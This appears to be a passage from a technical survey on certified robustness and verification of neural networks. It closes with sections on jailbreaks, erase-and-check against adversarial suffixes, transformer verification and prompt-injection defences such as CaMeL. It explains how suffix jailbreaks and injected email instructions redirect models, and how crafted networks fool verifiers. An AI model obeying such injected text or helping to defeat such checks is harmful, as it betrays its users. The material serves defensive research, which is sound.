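De Palma's CC-Dist trains the student with CC-IBP while also making its internal features, the values that enter its last layer, resemble the teacher's. Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, average certified accuracy rose from 63.51% to 64.43%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 79.83% to 81.59%. At ε = 8/255, only accuracy on unaltered images clearly improved. Teachers without adversarial training gave worse results, so the student benefited from what the teacher had learned from attacks.

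Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT instead trains the student on attacked images to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives to the original images. An IBP loss pushes the student towards certifiability. In a separate test without the IBP loss, Melis and colleagues trained a student to copy the teacher on unaltered images only. At ε = 2/255, that student kept 30.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. Copying a robust teacher was not enough without also training the student on attacked images.

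Compared with published results for IBP alone, AD-CERT raised certified accuracy from 55.99% to 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, from 35.28% to 35.84% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and from 19.82% to 28.19% on TinyImageNet. MTL-IBP had already achieved most of the first and third gains without the teacher model that AD-CERT uses. Its certified accuracies in the three settings were 64.41%, 35.41% and 27.73%.

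The teacher itself therefore adds between 0.4 and 0.7 points, which is about as much as results vary by chance. Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points when they repeated training with different random seeds. Their better-tuned MTL-IBP network reached 30.67% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, more than either method with a teacher. De Palma's repeated runs are better evidence that a teacher helps, because they compare the same loss with and without one, and most of the gains at small ε are larger than the variation between runs.

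### Current levels of certified accuracy

For a 2026 competition between verifiers, Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran a complete verifier on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 was 66.04%, with 83.54% accuracy on unaltered images. At ε = 8/255, the figures were 35.49% and 57.19%.

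At ε = 2/255, 66.04% is higher than any figure that Kaulen and colleagues, Melis and colleagues or De Palma report. At ε = 8/255, AD-CERT is slightly ahead with 35.84%, and SortNet's 40.39% is well ahead of both. These comparisons are only approximate because the papers differ in how settings were chosen and how long the verifier could run.

The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, or 4.99%. The rate varied widely across the six networks, four of which were for CIFAR-10 and two for TinyImageNet. For the best network at ε = 2/255, it was 6.58%, and true robust accuracy would be 72.62% if all those images were robust. At ε = 8/255, only 1.34% of checks ran out of time, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed 36.83%. A perfect verifier would therefore barely raise certified accuracy at that radius, and substantial progress requires better networks.

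A wider network at ε = 2/255 had a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%, but 14.33% of its checks ran out of time. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, so it may be the more robust of the two. The ranking by certified accuracy partly reflects which network is easier to check.

Checking also takes a long time. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 with the same 1,000-second limit. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and did not change their comparison between networks.

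### Why accuracy under attack is higher

AD-CERT's teachers and students share the same seven-layer design, so they give a fairly direct comparison between the two kinds of defence on CIFAR-10.

| ε | Teacher under AutoAttack | Student under AutoAttack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The student's certified accuracy is 7.3 points below the teacher's accuracy under attack at ε = 2/255 and 6.2 points below it at ε = 8/255. The student's lower accuracy under the same attack accounts for 4.0 points of the gap at the smaller ε and 5.3 at the larger. The remaining 3.3 and 0.9 points come from inputs for which the attack found no adversarial example but the verifier could not prove robustness.

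Most of the measured gap at ε = 8/255 therefore comes from training a network to be certifiable. The student's accuracy on unaltered images is also almost 20 points below the teacher's. A plausible reason is that, as the small network illustrates, keeping interval bounds tight forces the network to respond less to its input, including to differences it needs to tell classes apart.

The gap may also look larger than it is, because nobody knows how robust the teachers are. De Palma ran a verifier on similar teachers, using the first 500 test images and up to 600 seconds per image. It certified 1.2% of the images at ε = 2/255 and none at ε = 8/255. The teachers' true robust accuracy could lie almost anywhere between these figures and their accuracy under attack.

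Network size adds to the gap between the best empirical and certified defences. Empirical defences can use very large networks because an attack only has to run the network and compute gradients. Complete verification becomes much harder as networks grow, and the seven-layer network is small by current standards. De Palma and colleagues, who studied empirical robustness, write that the wide gap has severely limited the use of certified defences.

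Certified training does not always lower accuracy under attack. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, AD-CERT's student kept 94.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with its teacher's 93.83%. Interval bounds can also fix a known fault in adversarial training. When training uses a one-step attack to save time, accuracy under PGD sometimes drops suddenly to about zero, while the network still withstands the one-step attack. De Palma and colleagues found that adding an IBP term to the loss prevented this in common test settings. On CIFAR-10, with a shallower network and longer training, IBP alone gave higher accuracy under attack at large ε than adversarial training with ten-step PGD. Bounds can therefore sometimes replace attacks in training, even when the goal is only an empirical defence.

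## How attacks and verifiers check each other

Certified accuracy is only as reliable as the verifier that computed it, and the verifier may have bugs. Attacks can expose these errors, because a single adversarial example inside a certified set shows that something went wrong. A complete verifier can in turn measure how far an attack falls short of the best possible one.

### Grading an attack with an exact verifier

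Some attacks look for the smallest change that fools a network instead of staying within a fixed ε. The distance they return is an upper limit on the true minimum, because a smaller change might also work. Carlini and colleagues found the true minimum by binary search with Reluplex, the complete verifier mentioned earlier. They started with a lower bound of zero and an upper bound equal to the attack's distance, and at each step they ran Reluplex at the midpoint. If it proved that there was no adversarial example within that distance, they raised the lower bound to the midpoint. If it found one, they reduced the upper bound. They stopped when the bounds were less than 0.001 apart.

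On the small network with margin 1 − |x|, PGD finds an adversarial example at x = 1.05, so the search starts with the interval from 0 to 1.05. The verifier proves the network robust at the first four midpoints, which are 0.525, 0.788, 0.919 and 0.984. At the fifth, 1.017, it finds an adversarial example. The smallest successful change therefore lies between 0.984 and 1.017, and the change PGD found was between 3% and 7% too large.

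Carlini and colleagues' network had 24 neurons in each of its three layers and classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. They took 10 test images and tried to turn each into all 9 wrong labels, which made 90 searches per network and distance measure. When they limited the largest change to any pixel, the results of Carlini and Wagner's attack were on average about 12% from the optimum. In the worst cases, gradient descent had started in the wrong direction. A small push towards the true minimum was enough for the attack to reach it, but finding that direction requires running the verifier first.

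They repeated the searches on a copy of the network trained with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, the smallest change that fooled the network rose 4.2-fold on average, from 0.039 to 0.165. The average change found by the attack alone rose by a similar factor, from 0.042 to 0.18. The attack came about equally close to the optimum on both networks, so the training had made the network harder to fool and had not just disabled the attack, as defensive distillation did. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the adversarially trained network was easier to fool than the original, by 12.8% on average.

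The 35 cases may not be typical, because Reluplex timed out on 52 of the 90 searches for the ordinary network and on 9 for the trained one. The networks were also tiny. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence that fails on large networks will probably fail on small ones too, so an exact test on a small network can expose a bad defence. Success on a small network is weaker evidence, because the defence may still fail on a large one.

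### Attack first, then bounds, then cases

Many verifiers run an attack before they try to prove anything. If the property is false, no proof exists, and a verifier that looks for one may use up all its time, while an attack can often find a counterexample in seconds. If the attack fails, the verifier computes bounds, and if these are too loose, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one, a method called branch and bound.

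The small network needs a different stage at each of the three earlier values of ε. The attack finds an adversarial example at ε = 1.2, IBP proves robustness at ε = 0.4, and ε = 0.6 requires a split into two cases.

The 2026 verification competition gives a rough idea of how much each stage contributes. According to Ladner and colleagues, its regular track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds, which are tighter than intervals, and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 instances, or 94%. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples with PGD, then tries two kinds of linear bound, and stops without an answer if both fail.

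| Tool | Solved | Counterexamples | Proofs | Incorrect result or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 355 | 204 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. So a plain attack can refute most of the false properties that verifiers refute, while proving true ones takes much more complex methods. The 85% figure depends heavily on one sentence-classification benchmark, where both tools found 662 counterexamples. Without it, SuperSimple found 345 and the winner 520. But SuperSimple has no results on eight benchmarks, which account for 95 of the 175-counterexample gap.

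The choice of benchmark images also affects these counts. The benchmarks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet leave out images that a basic verifier could certify, but include some with known adversarial examples to catch false proofs. A benchmark of vision transformers leaves out every image on which a strong PGD attack succeeded.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved only 56 fewer instances than a verifier that researchers have developed for years, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. AI agents can evidently write a competitive verifier. But the absence of recorded errors is weak evidence that all its proofs are right, because of how the competition detects errors.

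### How the competition catches false proofs

For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample. If the output violates the property, the proof was wrong, and the tool that reported it loses 150 points, whereas a correct answer would have earned it 10. A false proof is therefore penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample.

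Under this rule, SobolBox got credit for 204 failed attacks as if they were proofs. It samples inputs, searches around the most promising ones, and reports the property as proved if the outputs it has seen stay clear of any violation. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". On two benchmarks, SobolBox solved every instance and shared first place with α,β-CROWN.

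The results are harder to judge for ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, which reported proofs for all 200 instances of the vision-transformer benchmark. The competition's winner proved 123. ACT got full marks because no tool found a counterexample. Its proofs may be sound, but the benchmark is a poor test of soundness, according to its designers, because they had removed the images whose classification an attack could change. In 2023, a version of the verifier Marabou also reported 100% on a vision-transformer benchmark, and its results turned out to be unsound.

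The table of incorrect results also includes violations reported without a valid counterexample, which get the same penalty as false proofs. Agate has by far the most entries, 955, but its developer, David Shriver, says a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made its counterexamples invalid. We can learn little from these entries about whether Agate's 254 proofs were correct.

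Even a counterexample can be hard to judge when it is very close to the boundary. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that were slightly outside the property's limits, so a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's output falls short of violating the property by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not penalise other tools' proofs because of it.

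### Planted counterexamples

A better test needs instances whose answers are already known. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify particular inputs that attacks would be unlikely to find. Zimmermann and colleagues similarly plant adversarial examples, but to test whether an attack is effective. In *SoundnessBench* the planted examples have to escape the attack, because a verifier that finds one at the first stage stops before attempting a proof.

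The training loss had two parts. The first made the network give the planted input a wrong label, but only by a small margin, since a large one would have made the example easier to find. The second was adversarial training on the rest of the perturbation set, to remove any other adversarial examples. The two parts conflict, and training on each new attack tended to undo what the network had learned from earlier ones, so Zhou and colleagues trained on the attacks from the last 300 rounds together. They then discarded every planted example that AutoAttack or PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps could find, which left 206 of 260.

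Any verifier that reports a proof for one of these 206 instances is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found false proofs from three well-known verifiers:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false proofs for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small patch of an image with its mean. Both relied on the same software library for their bounds. The library assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap, and it silently gave wrong bounds when they did.
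- The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 19 of the 20 planted examples in vision transformers and for all 10 in one other network. Its developers suspect a problem with an external solver but have not found the exact cause.

The developers of the shared library have since fixed the bug. Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would not have revealed it, since both verifiers made the same mistake.

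This supports the checking claim, although no attack found the counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues used attack research to hide them, and knew where they were because they had put them there. The 2026 competition included 60 instances of this kind. SuperSimple's PGD search found none of the counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and vibecheck found 39, so good verifiers can now find many that a standard attack misses. The test can reveal a bug in a verifier but can't show that it has none, and the test networks are much smaller than those people use in practice.

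### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

A verifier without any programming errors can still give a misleading result, because it usually proves something about a network that computes with real numbers. Computers round. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, which is one too few for 2⁵³ + 1, so the computer rounds that number to 2⁵³. The order of a sum then matters:

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0  but  2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

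Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point rounding errors to show that the verifier MIPVerify can wrongly certify a network as robust. They started with an image on which MIPVerify had certified the network, and darkened it until the certification only just held. They then used MIPVerify to find the allowed change that brought the network closest to an error. Finally, they randomly altered the pixels by up to about 0.0000002, staying within the allowed perturbations, until rounding errors made the network output a wrong label.

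Jia and Rinard tested their attack on 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using five standard ways of computing a network's convolutional layers, for 320 cases in total. In 82 of them, they found an adversarial example that MIPVerify had ruled out. Of these, 32 came from a fast GPU method that makes larger rounding errors than the others. Jia and Rinard deliberately looked for borderline images, so the result does not mean a quarter of ordinary certificates are false. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified none of the darkened MNIST images, because its looser bounds left some room for error.

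Jia and Rinard argue that proving robustness at ε = 0.1 and promising it only for ε = 0.09999, to deal with rounding errors, guarantees nothing, and that someone who supplies the network can scale its scores to make the errors larger. They built such a network, and CROWN declared it robust although it had adversarial examples. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues designed a network to trigger numerical errors in the solver that some verifiers depend on. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) reports that this network fooled three of the verifiers tested, all of which use optimisation in some form.

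Szász and colleagues' own attack works even if the verifier makes no numerical errors. They add a neuron to the network whose weights form a sum like the one above. The neuron's output depends on the precision of the computer's arithmetic or the order in which it adds, and an attacker can use it to switch on any behaviour. One of their networks classified 98.11% of MNIST images correctly with 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% with 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor, was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one by one.

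They tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. All eight detected the second network's hidden behaviour, but none detected the behaviour that depends on precision. All eight also missed a third network that misbehaves only under a few unusual orders of addition. None of the systems Szász and colleagues tried used such an order, so this last failure is more theoretical.

Verifying with exact arithmetic would not help, because the network people actually run rounds its calculations, and the proof would not cover that rounding. The attack only works if the attacker chooses some of the weights, so it is a serious concern for anyone who accepts a stranger's network because it comes with a certificate, and less of a concern for a company that trains its own. One possible solution is to fix the precision and order of every operation and have the verifier follow them, rounding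 its bounds outwards at each step. Another is to restrict the network to values coarse enough that rounding errors cannot accumulate. Both limit which hardware and software people can use.

### A false privacy guarantee

The same gap between a proof and a running program exists in differential privacy, which guarantees that a result is almost as likely without any one person's data as with it. In *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Stevens and colleagues proposed a training method with a proof and published code for it. They promised c = 1.23 in the earlier definition, so adding or removing one training example would make any outcome at most 23% more likely, apart from a negligible extra term.

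In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested this promise with an attack. They trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one mislabelled image with a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They measured each model's loss on that image and guessed that the image had been in the training data if the loss was below 2.64. They made that guess for 4,922 of the models that had seen the image and 174 of those that had not. Even after a very cautious allowance for chance, the ratio between the two was at least 16, so the promised limit of 1.23 was false.

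The method protects privacy by limiting how much any one example can affect the model and then adding enough noise to hide that effect. The code divided each example's contribution by the batch size, 4,096, before applying the limit. It then divided by 4,096 again when calculating the noise, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. Stevens and colleagues acknowledged the error and began correcting it.

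The attack showed that something was wrong, but Tramèr and colleagues had to read the code to find the cause. They also point out a much simpler check that the code would have failed. If one example can change a sum by at most s, then a batch of 4,096 examples cannot add up to more than 4,096 times s. They estimate that the attack needed only 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, to reject the claim with 99% confidence. A failed attack would not have confirmed the guarantee, since another image might have worked.

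Checks that examine a program's internal steps can be more efficient. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) run a program on two datasets that differ in one person's record. On the second run, they replay the noisy outputs recorded on the first. Any later step that is supposed to use only those outputs should then behave identically in both runs. If it doesn't, private data has leaked into it. They also check whether the inputs to each noise-adding step differ by more than the program assumes they can. They found 13 violations of the promised guarantees in 12 open-source libraries. Because these tests compare two runs directly, they don't need thousands of trained models, and they also indicate which step is at fault.

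### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample lets anyone confirm that a property is false without trusting the program that found it. Proof-producing verifiers are meant to do the same for true properties. They write out each proof in full so that a second, much simpler program can check it.

For the small network at ε = 0.6, a complete proof has two cases. When x ≥ 0, the margin is 1 − x. An adversarial example would need 1 − x ≤ 0, and the perturbation set requires x ≤ 0.6. Adding the two inequalities gives 1 ≤ 0.6, which is impossible. The case x ≤ 0 follows by symmetry. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover the whole range and that the arithmetic is correct. The proof's validity does not depend on how the verifier found it, or on whether a person or an AI agent wrote the verifier.

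Proofs for larger ReLU networks can take the same form, but the number of cases may be enormous. Because certifying robustness is coNP-complete, some robust networks have no proof short enough to check quickly, unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Zhou and colleagues also note that the proof-producing verifier Isac and colleagues presented in 2022 works only with one particular verifier and cannot test others. Research on such proofs is growing, and Ladner and colleagues say that requiring them is a long-term goal of the competition. A tool such as SobolBox, which produces no proofs, would then get no credit for its failed searches.

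A checker would also have caught the error with average pooling if its own description of that layer was correct. If the checker and the verifier had the same error in their descriptions of the network, a false proof would still pass. A checked proof also covers only the chosen perturbation set, and usually only the version of the network that computes with real numbers. Szász and colleagues' hidden neuron could pass the check because the statement about real numbers is true. Stevens and colleagues' privacy code would pass too if the checker examined only the algorithm on paper. Catching errors like these requires testing the program that people run, which an attack does, but only at the inputs it tries.

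## What can be proved about language models

To certify an image classifier, researchers must state exactly which inputs the attacker may submit and which answers count as wrong. Both are hard to specify for a language model because it accepts almost any text and replies with text. Researchers have still proved several results about language models and the systems around them, but each is much narrower than a proof that the model is safe.

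### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce output its safeguards should block. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that jailbreaks and related attacks are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks that make small changes to images, a problem researchers had not solved after a decade of work.

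Nobody has a formal definition of "harmful", so researchers usually use another language model to judge the output. These judges make mistakes, and attackers can fool them. The method is also circular, since a defence could run the same judge internally and block whatever it rejects. That defence would get a perfect score no matter how much harmful text the judge missed.

The allowed inputs are just as hard to define. An image classifier's right answer depends on the image, so it made sense to study small changes to an original image. A language model should never give out dangerous instructions, whatever the input, so there is no original to compare against. Researchers therefore almost always let the attacker write anything, and some attackers can also retrain the model.

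Automatic search is also weaker on text. Words can't be changed gradually, and there is no formula for harm whose gradient an attack could follow, so attackers often optimize for a substitute goal, such as making the reply begin with agreement. In early 2025, human experts still found better attacks than programs did, so trainers mostly had to train against attacks they already knew. Search has improved since then, and Nasr and colleagues used it alongside human attackers to bypass 12 defences later that year.

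Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard to say what a language model must never output, because an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They are responding to the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than misclassifications, since the defender only has to rule out certain outputs. For scientific work, they recommend narrow, formally stated problems. All existing proofs concern problems of this kind.

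### Erasing parts of a prompt

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One early jailbreak method adds a string of seemingly meaningless tokens to the end of a harmful request. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens, so nobody can check them all.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found a way around this in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Their procedure, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels a text as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole input, then on the input without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It rejects the input if the filter flags any version as harmful.

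Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and an attacker adds a string α of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions is then P itself, so the procedure rejects the attacked input too:

if the filter flags P, erase-and-check flags P + α for every α of at most d tokens

With d = 20, this takes 21 checks. The same argument works when the attacker can add tokens elsewhere, but the procedure then has to try every place they might be in an input of n tokens.

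| Where the attacker adds up to d tokens | Growth in the number of checks | Checks for n = 100, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | nd | about 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | nᵈ | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

With a small, fast filter, Kumar and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover one block of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds to cover six scattered tokens.

The certificate depends entirely on the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. A filter that used the language model Llama 2 recognised 92% of 520 such prompts, so its certified rate is also 92%. The small filter, a text classifier trained for the task, recognised all 120 of its test prompts, but these came from the same collection as its training examples. The certificate does not apply if an attacker rewords the request instead of adding to it, because erasing tokens does not restore the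 original.

The certificate also covers only harmful prompts that the filter misses, not safe prompts that it flags. A filter that flagged every text would have a perfect certificate but make the model useless. Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm, although at d = 20 both filters still passed at least 97% of safe prompts.

Kumar and colleagues took their first threat model from an existing attack. They also covered attacks that scatter their tokens, though they knew of none. They could compute the certified rate without any attacks, but needed one to test a faster version that checks a random 30% of the shortened texts. This version caught more than 90% of attacked prompts, but it comes with no guarantee.

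### Boxes around sentences

Another approach is to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and verify a small classifier that takes the embedding as input. The embedding is a point in space, so a verifier can check the classifier on all the points in a box around it, much as it does for a set of altered images.

The safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues included in their 2026 competition, does this for two tasks: recognising when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, and recognising medical queries. Its designers took each sentence of the relevant class and generated variants with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing. They then drew the smallest box containing the variants' embeddings. The property to prove is

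for every point z in the box, the classifier's score for the relevant class is the higher one

The embeddings have 30 coordinates, and the classifier has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. The language model that produces the embeddings is far larger and is not verified.

A box can leave out paraphrases its designers did not think of, and it always includes points they did not intend. For example, if two sentences are represented by the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), the smallest upright box around them also contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), which may be nothing like either sentence. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners. In *NLP Verification*, the work behind the benchmark, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) report that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to real sentences, a mismatch they call the embedding gap. This gap also makes counterexamples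 hard to interpret, because the points verifiers find may not be the embedding of anything a person could type.

A verified box may guarantee a wrong answer. Casadio and colleagues used a language model to rephrase a message that ended with a question about whether the chatbot was human. In one result, the question had become whether the chatbot enjoyed conversation. If that sentence's embedding falls inside the box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will confuse the two questions.

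Smaller boxes are easier to verify but contain fewer unseen sentences. Casadio and colleagues improved both verifiability and coverage by building boxes from variants of a sentence instead of using a fixed radius, and by rotating the boxes to fit more closely. They also trained classifiers with PGD inside these boxes. They could verify more properties when they used more sophisticated variants in training, which is further evidence that attacks help in building certifiable models.

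### Verifying the transformer itself

To include the language model in the proof, a verifier has to analyze a transformer, the type of network used in nearly all language models. Its central operation, attention, computes how much each token draws on every other token. It multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input, then converts the results into weights that add up to 1.

Interval bounds lose too much information at both steps. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x · x between −1 and 1 as well, because it treats the two factors as independent, although a square is never negative. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example for the second step. Suppose three attention weights lie in these ranges:

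0.5 to 0.7,  0.3 to 0.5,  0.2 to 0.4

A verifier that considers each weight separately cannot prove that the first is the largest, because the first two could both be 0.5. But the weights must add up to 1, and their lower limits of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 already do. These are therefore the only possible weights, so the first is the largest.

Newer verifiers keep track of such connections. Many use zonotopes, sets that record which values rise and fall together. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (2021) used them to certify transformers against attackers who replace any of the words with synonyms. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) extended certification to changes that make a text longer or shorter. In 2026, Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen proposed ZonoGPT, a way of representing sets of values that is intended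 for large GPT models.

Zhang, Huang and their co-authors applied their method to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They can prove that a single attention unit in the first layer keeps giving the most weight to the same token when every embedding changes by up to ε. At ε = 0.0005, they proved this for one unit on all 60 test sentences, but for another unit, to which earlier research had assigned the same role, they proved it on only one sentence.

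They also bounded the whole model's output, but this bound is not strictly proved because it relies on an error term that they estimated by sampling and then doubled for safety. They found no counterexamples, and a looser bound that needs no sampling is available. For a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, each sample took about 45 minutes.

The set they cover is also very small. Their ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest text with one token replaced. The box therefore contains no text of the same length except the original, and an attacker who can only type cannot reach any other point in it.

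Complete verification is further behind. The vision transformers in Ladner and colleagues' competition have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their designers simplified them to make proofs feasible. Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) reports that standard verifiers have to fit all their matrices on a single graphics processor, and adapts methods from large-scale training to spread the work over several.

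*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every text up to a given length. More hardware would not make this possible. A proof has to cover a more structured set, such as the texts that fit a certain grammar. Some certified image classifiers limit how fast their output can change as the input changes, but this suits language models poorly because attention sometimes has to switch sharply from one token to another.

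The desired output can be easier to define when a model has a narrow task. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) considers a small GPT-2 model that turns a part's description into a sequence of operations. Engineers can state exact rules for such sequences, and a checker can test whether the model's outputs satisfy them.

### Controlling where untrusted text can go

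An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by reading web pages or sending email. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. A successful prompt injection is often easier to define than a successful jailbreak, because it can be defined by a specific action, such as the agent sending an email that it had no permission to send.

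CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, limits the consequences if the model is fooled. A language model first turns the user's request into a plan, written in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. The program that runs the plan records where each piece of data came from and checks that origin against a policy before every tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL treats the model as a black box, so the defence does not depend on recognising an attack's wording.

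Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's email and send the summary to Ana, a colleague. Under CaMeL, the plan is to read the email, summarise it and write to Ana. An instruction in the email to send the company's accounts to someone else cannot add that step to the plan. But the email can still make the summary false, and Ana will receive it, because CaMeL constrains the flow of data but not what the model writes in the summary.

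The theory behind such designs is information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where each label may go. *SPA* (2026) describes its two classic rules: secret data must not reach people who lack permission to see it, and untrusted data must not influence actions that require trusted data. A strict version of the second rule is called noninterference. If A(t, u) stands for the protected actions an agent takes after receiving trusted input t and untrusted input u, it requires

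A(t, u) = A(t, u′) for every t, u and u′

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the equation has to compare probabilities. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a property of this kind for every agent written in its small programming language. The proof covers the code that calls the model, but not what an observer might learn from whether the program finishes. An earlier system, FIDES, has a weaker secrecy guarantee because it does not track decisions that depend on secret data. Such a decision can reveal a secret bit without copying it, for example when a program sends "yes" if the bit is 1 and "no" if it is 0.

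*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) argues that noninterference is too strong a requirement for useful agents. If a user asks an agent to book whichever hotel a website recommends, the website has to influence the booking. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if it leaks only what the reference agent would also leak.

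Any plan can be made relatively secure by permanently removing every tool that an injection could misuse as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol proved this using a program that checks each step of the proof. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that a schedule fixed in advance determines when the model obeys injections, so it does not cover a model whose obedience depends on what it reads along the way. The restriction also makes the agent less useful, since an agent that has to read an email before answering it may no longer have the tool to send the answer.

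The classic rules date from the 1970s, about half a century before prompt injection, so nobody needed to know about the attack to develop the theory. But designers had to know that text an agent retrieves can act as a command before they could decide what to label as untrusted. Dongol's definition depends on the attack even more directly, because its reference agent is immune to prompt injection. This supports the practical form of the scope claim, that knowing about attacks helps people decide what a proof should cover, although the proofs themselves don't require a collection of attacks.

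*SPA* warns that when each tool has its own detailed policy, the guarantee depends on people writing every policy correctly and completely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that even restricted Python has features that make it hard to predict where data will flow.

### Proving things about the model or the system

The case for proving things about the surrounding system is that its rules are much easier to state than the model's. For example, "no email goes to an address outside the company" has an exact meaning, unlike "the model is not manipulated." A program that enforces the email rule also keeps working when the company replaces the model.

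But controlling data flow does little against jailbreaks, because the person asking the chatbot for dangerous instructions is the user the system trusts, and the answer goes back to that user. Casadio and colleagues give another case that depends on the model's judgement. Some proposed laws would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human when asked. People can ask this in countless ways, and a rule about tools cannot ensure that the chatbot recognises the question.

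The two approaches can be combined, and safeNLP's designers suggest using verified classifiers to screen inputs before they reach a larger model. Rando and colleagues worry that companies already rely on complicated layers of defences and on secrecy, which make rigorous testing difficult. Their objection is a good one against undisclosed filters, but it is weaker against a published design with a proof, because anyone can examine the proof's assumptions.

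Proofs about the system are currently much more useful for agents than proofs about the model. A proof of noninterference holds for every text an attacker could put in an email, whereas the box that Zhang, Huang and their co-authors certify around a GPT-2 input contains no other text of the same length.

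## Whether publishing an attack helps attackers or defenders more

Provers can learn from a published attack, but so can anyone who wants to use it. Attack research is dual-use, meaning that it is useful both for protecting systems and for harming them. People who object to publication on this ground rely on three premises:

- Publication gives attackers something that they lacked and can use.
- They would not soon have found it themselves.
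- Defenders cannot use it fast enough to prevent the harm.

If any of these is false, publication does little harm, because attackers gain nothing, learn of the attack only slightly earlier, or find that someone has already fixed the vulnerability. Even if all three are true, publication may be worth it, since it can also help people who build later systems.

### Why software bugs are a special case

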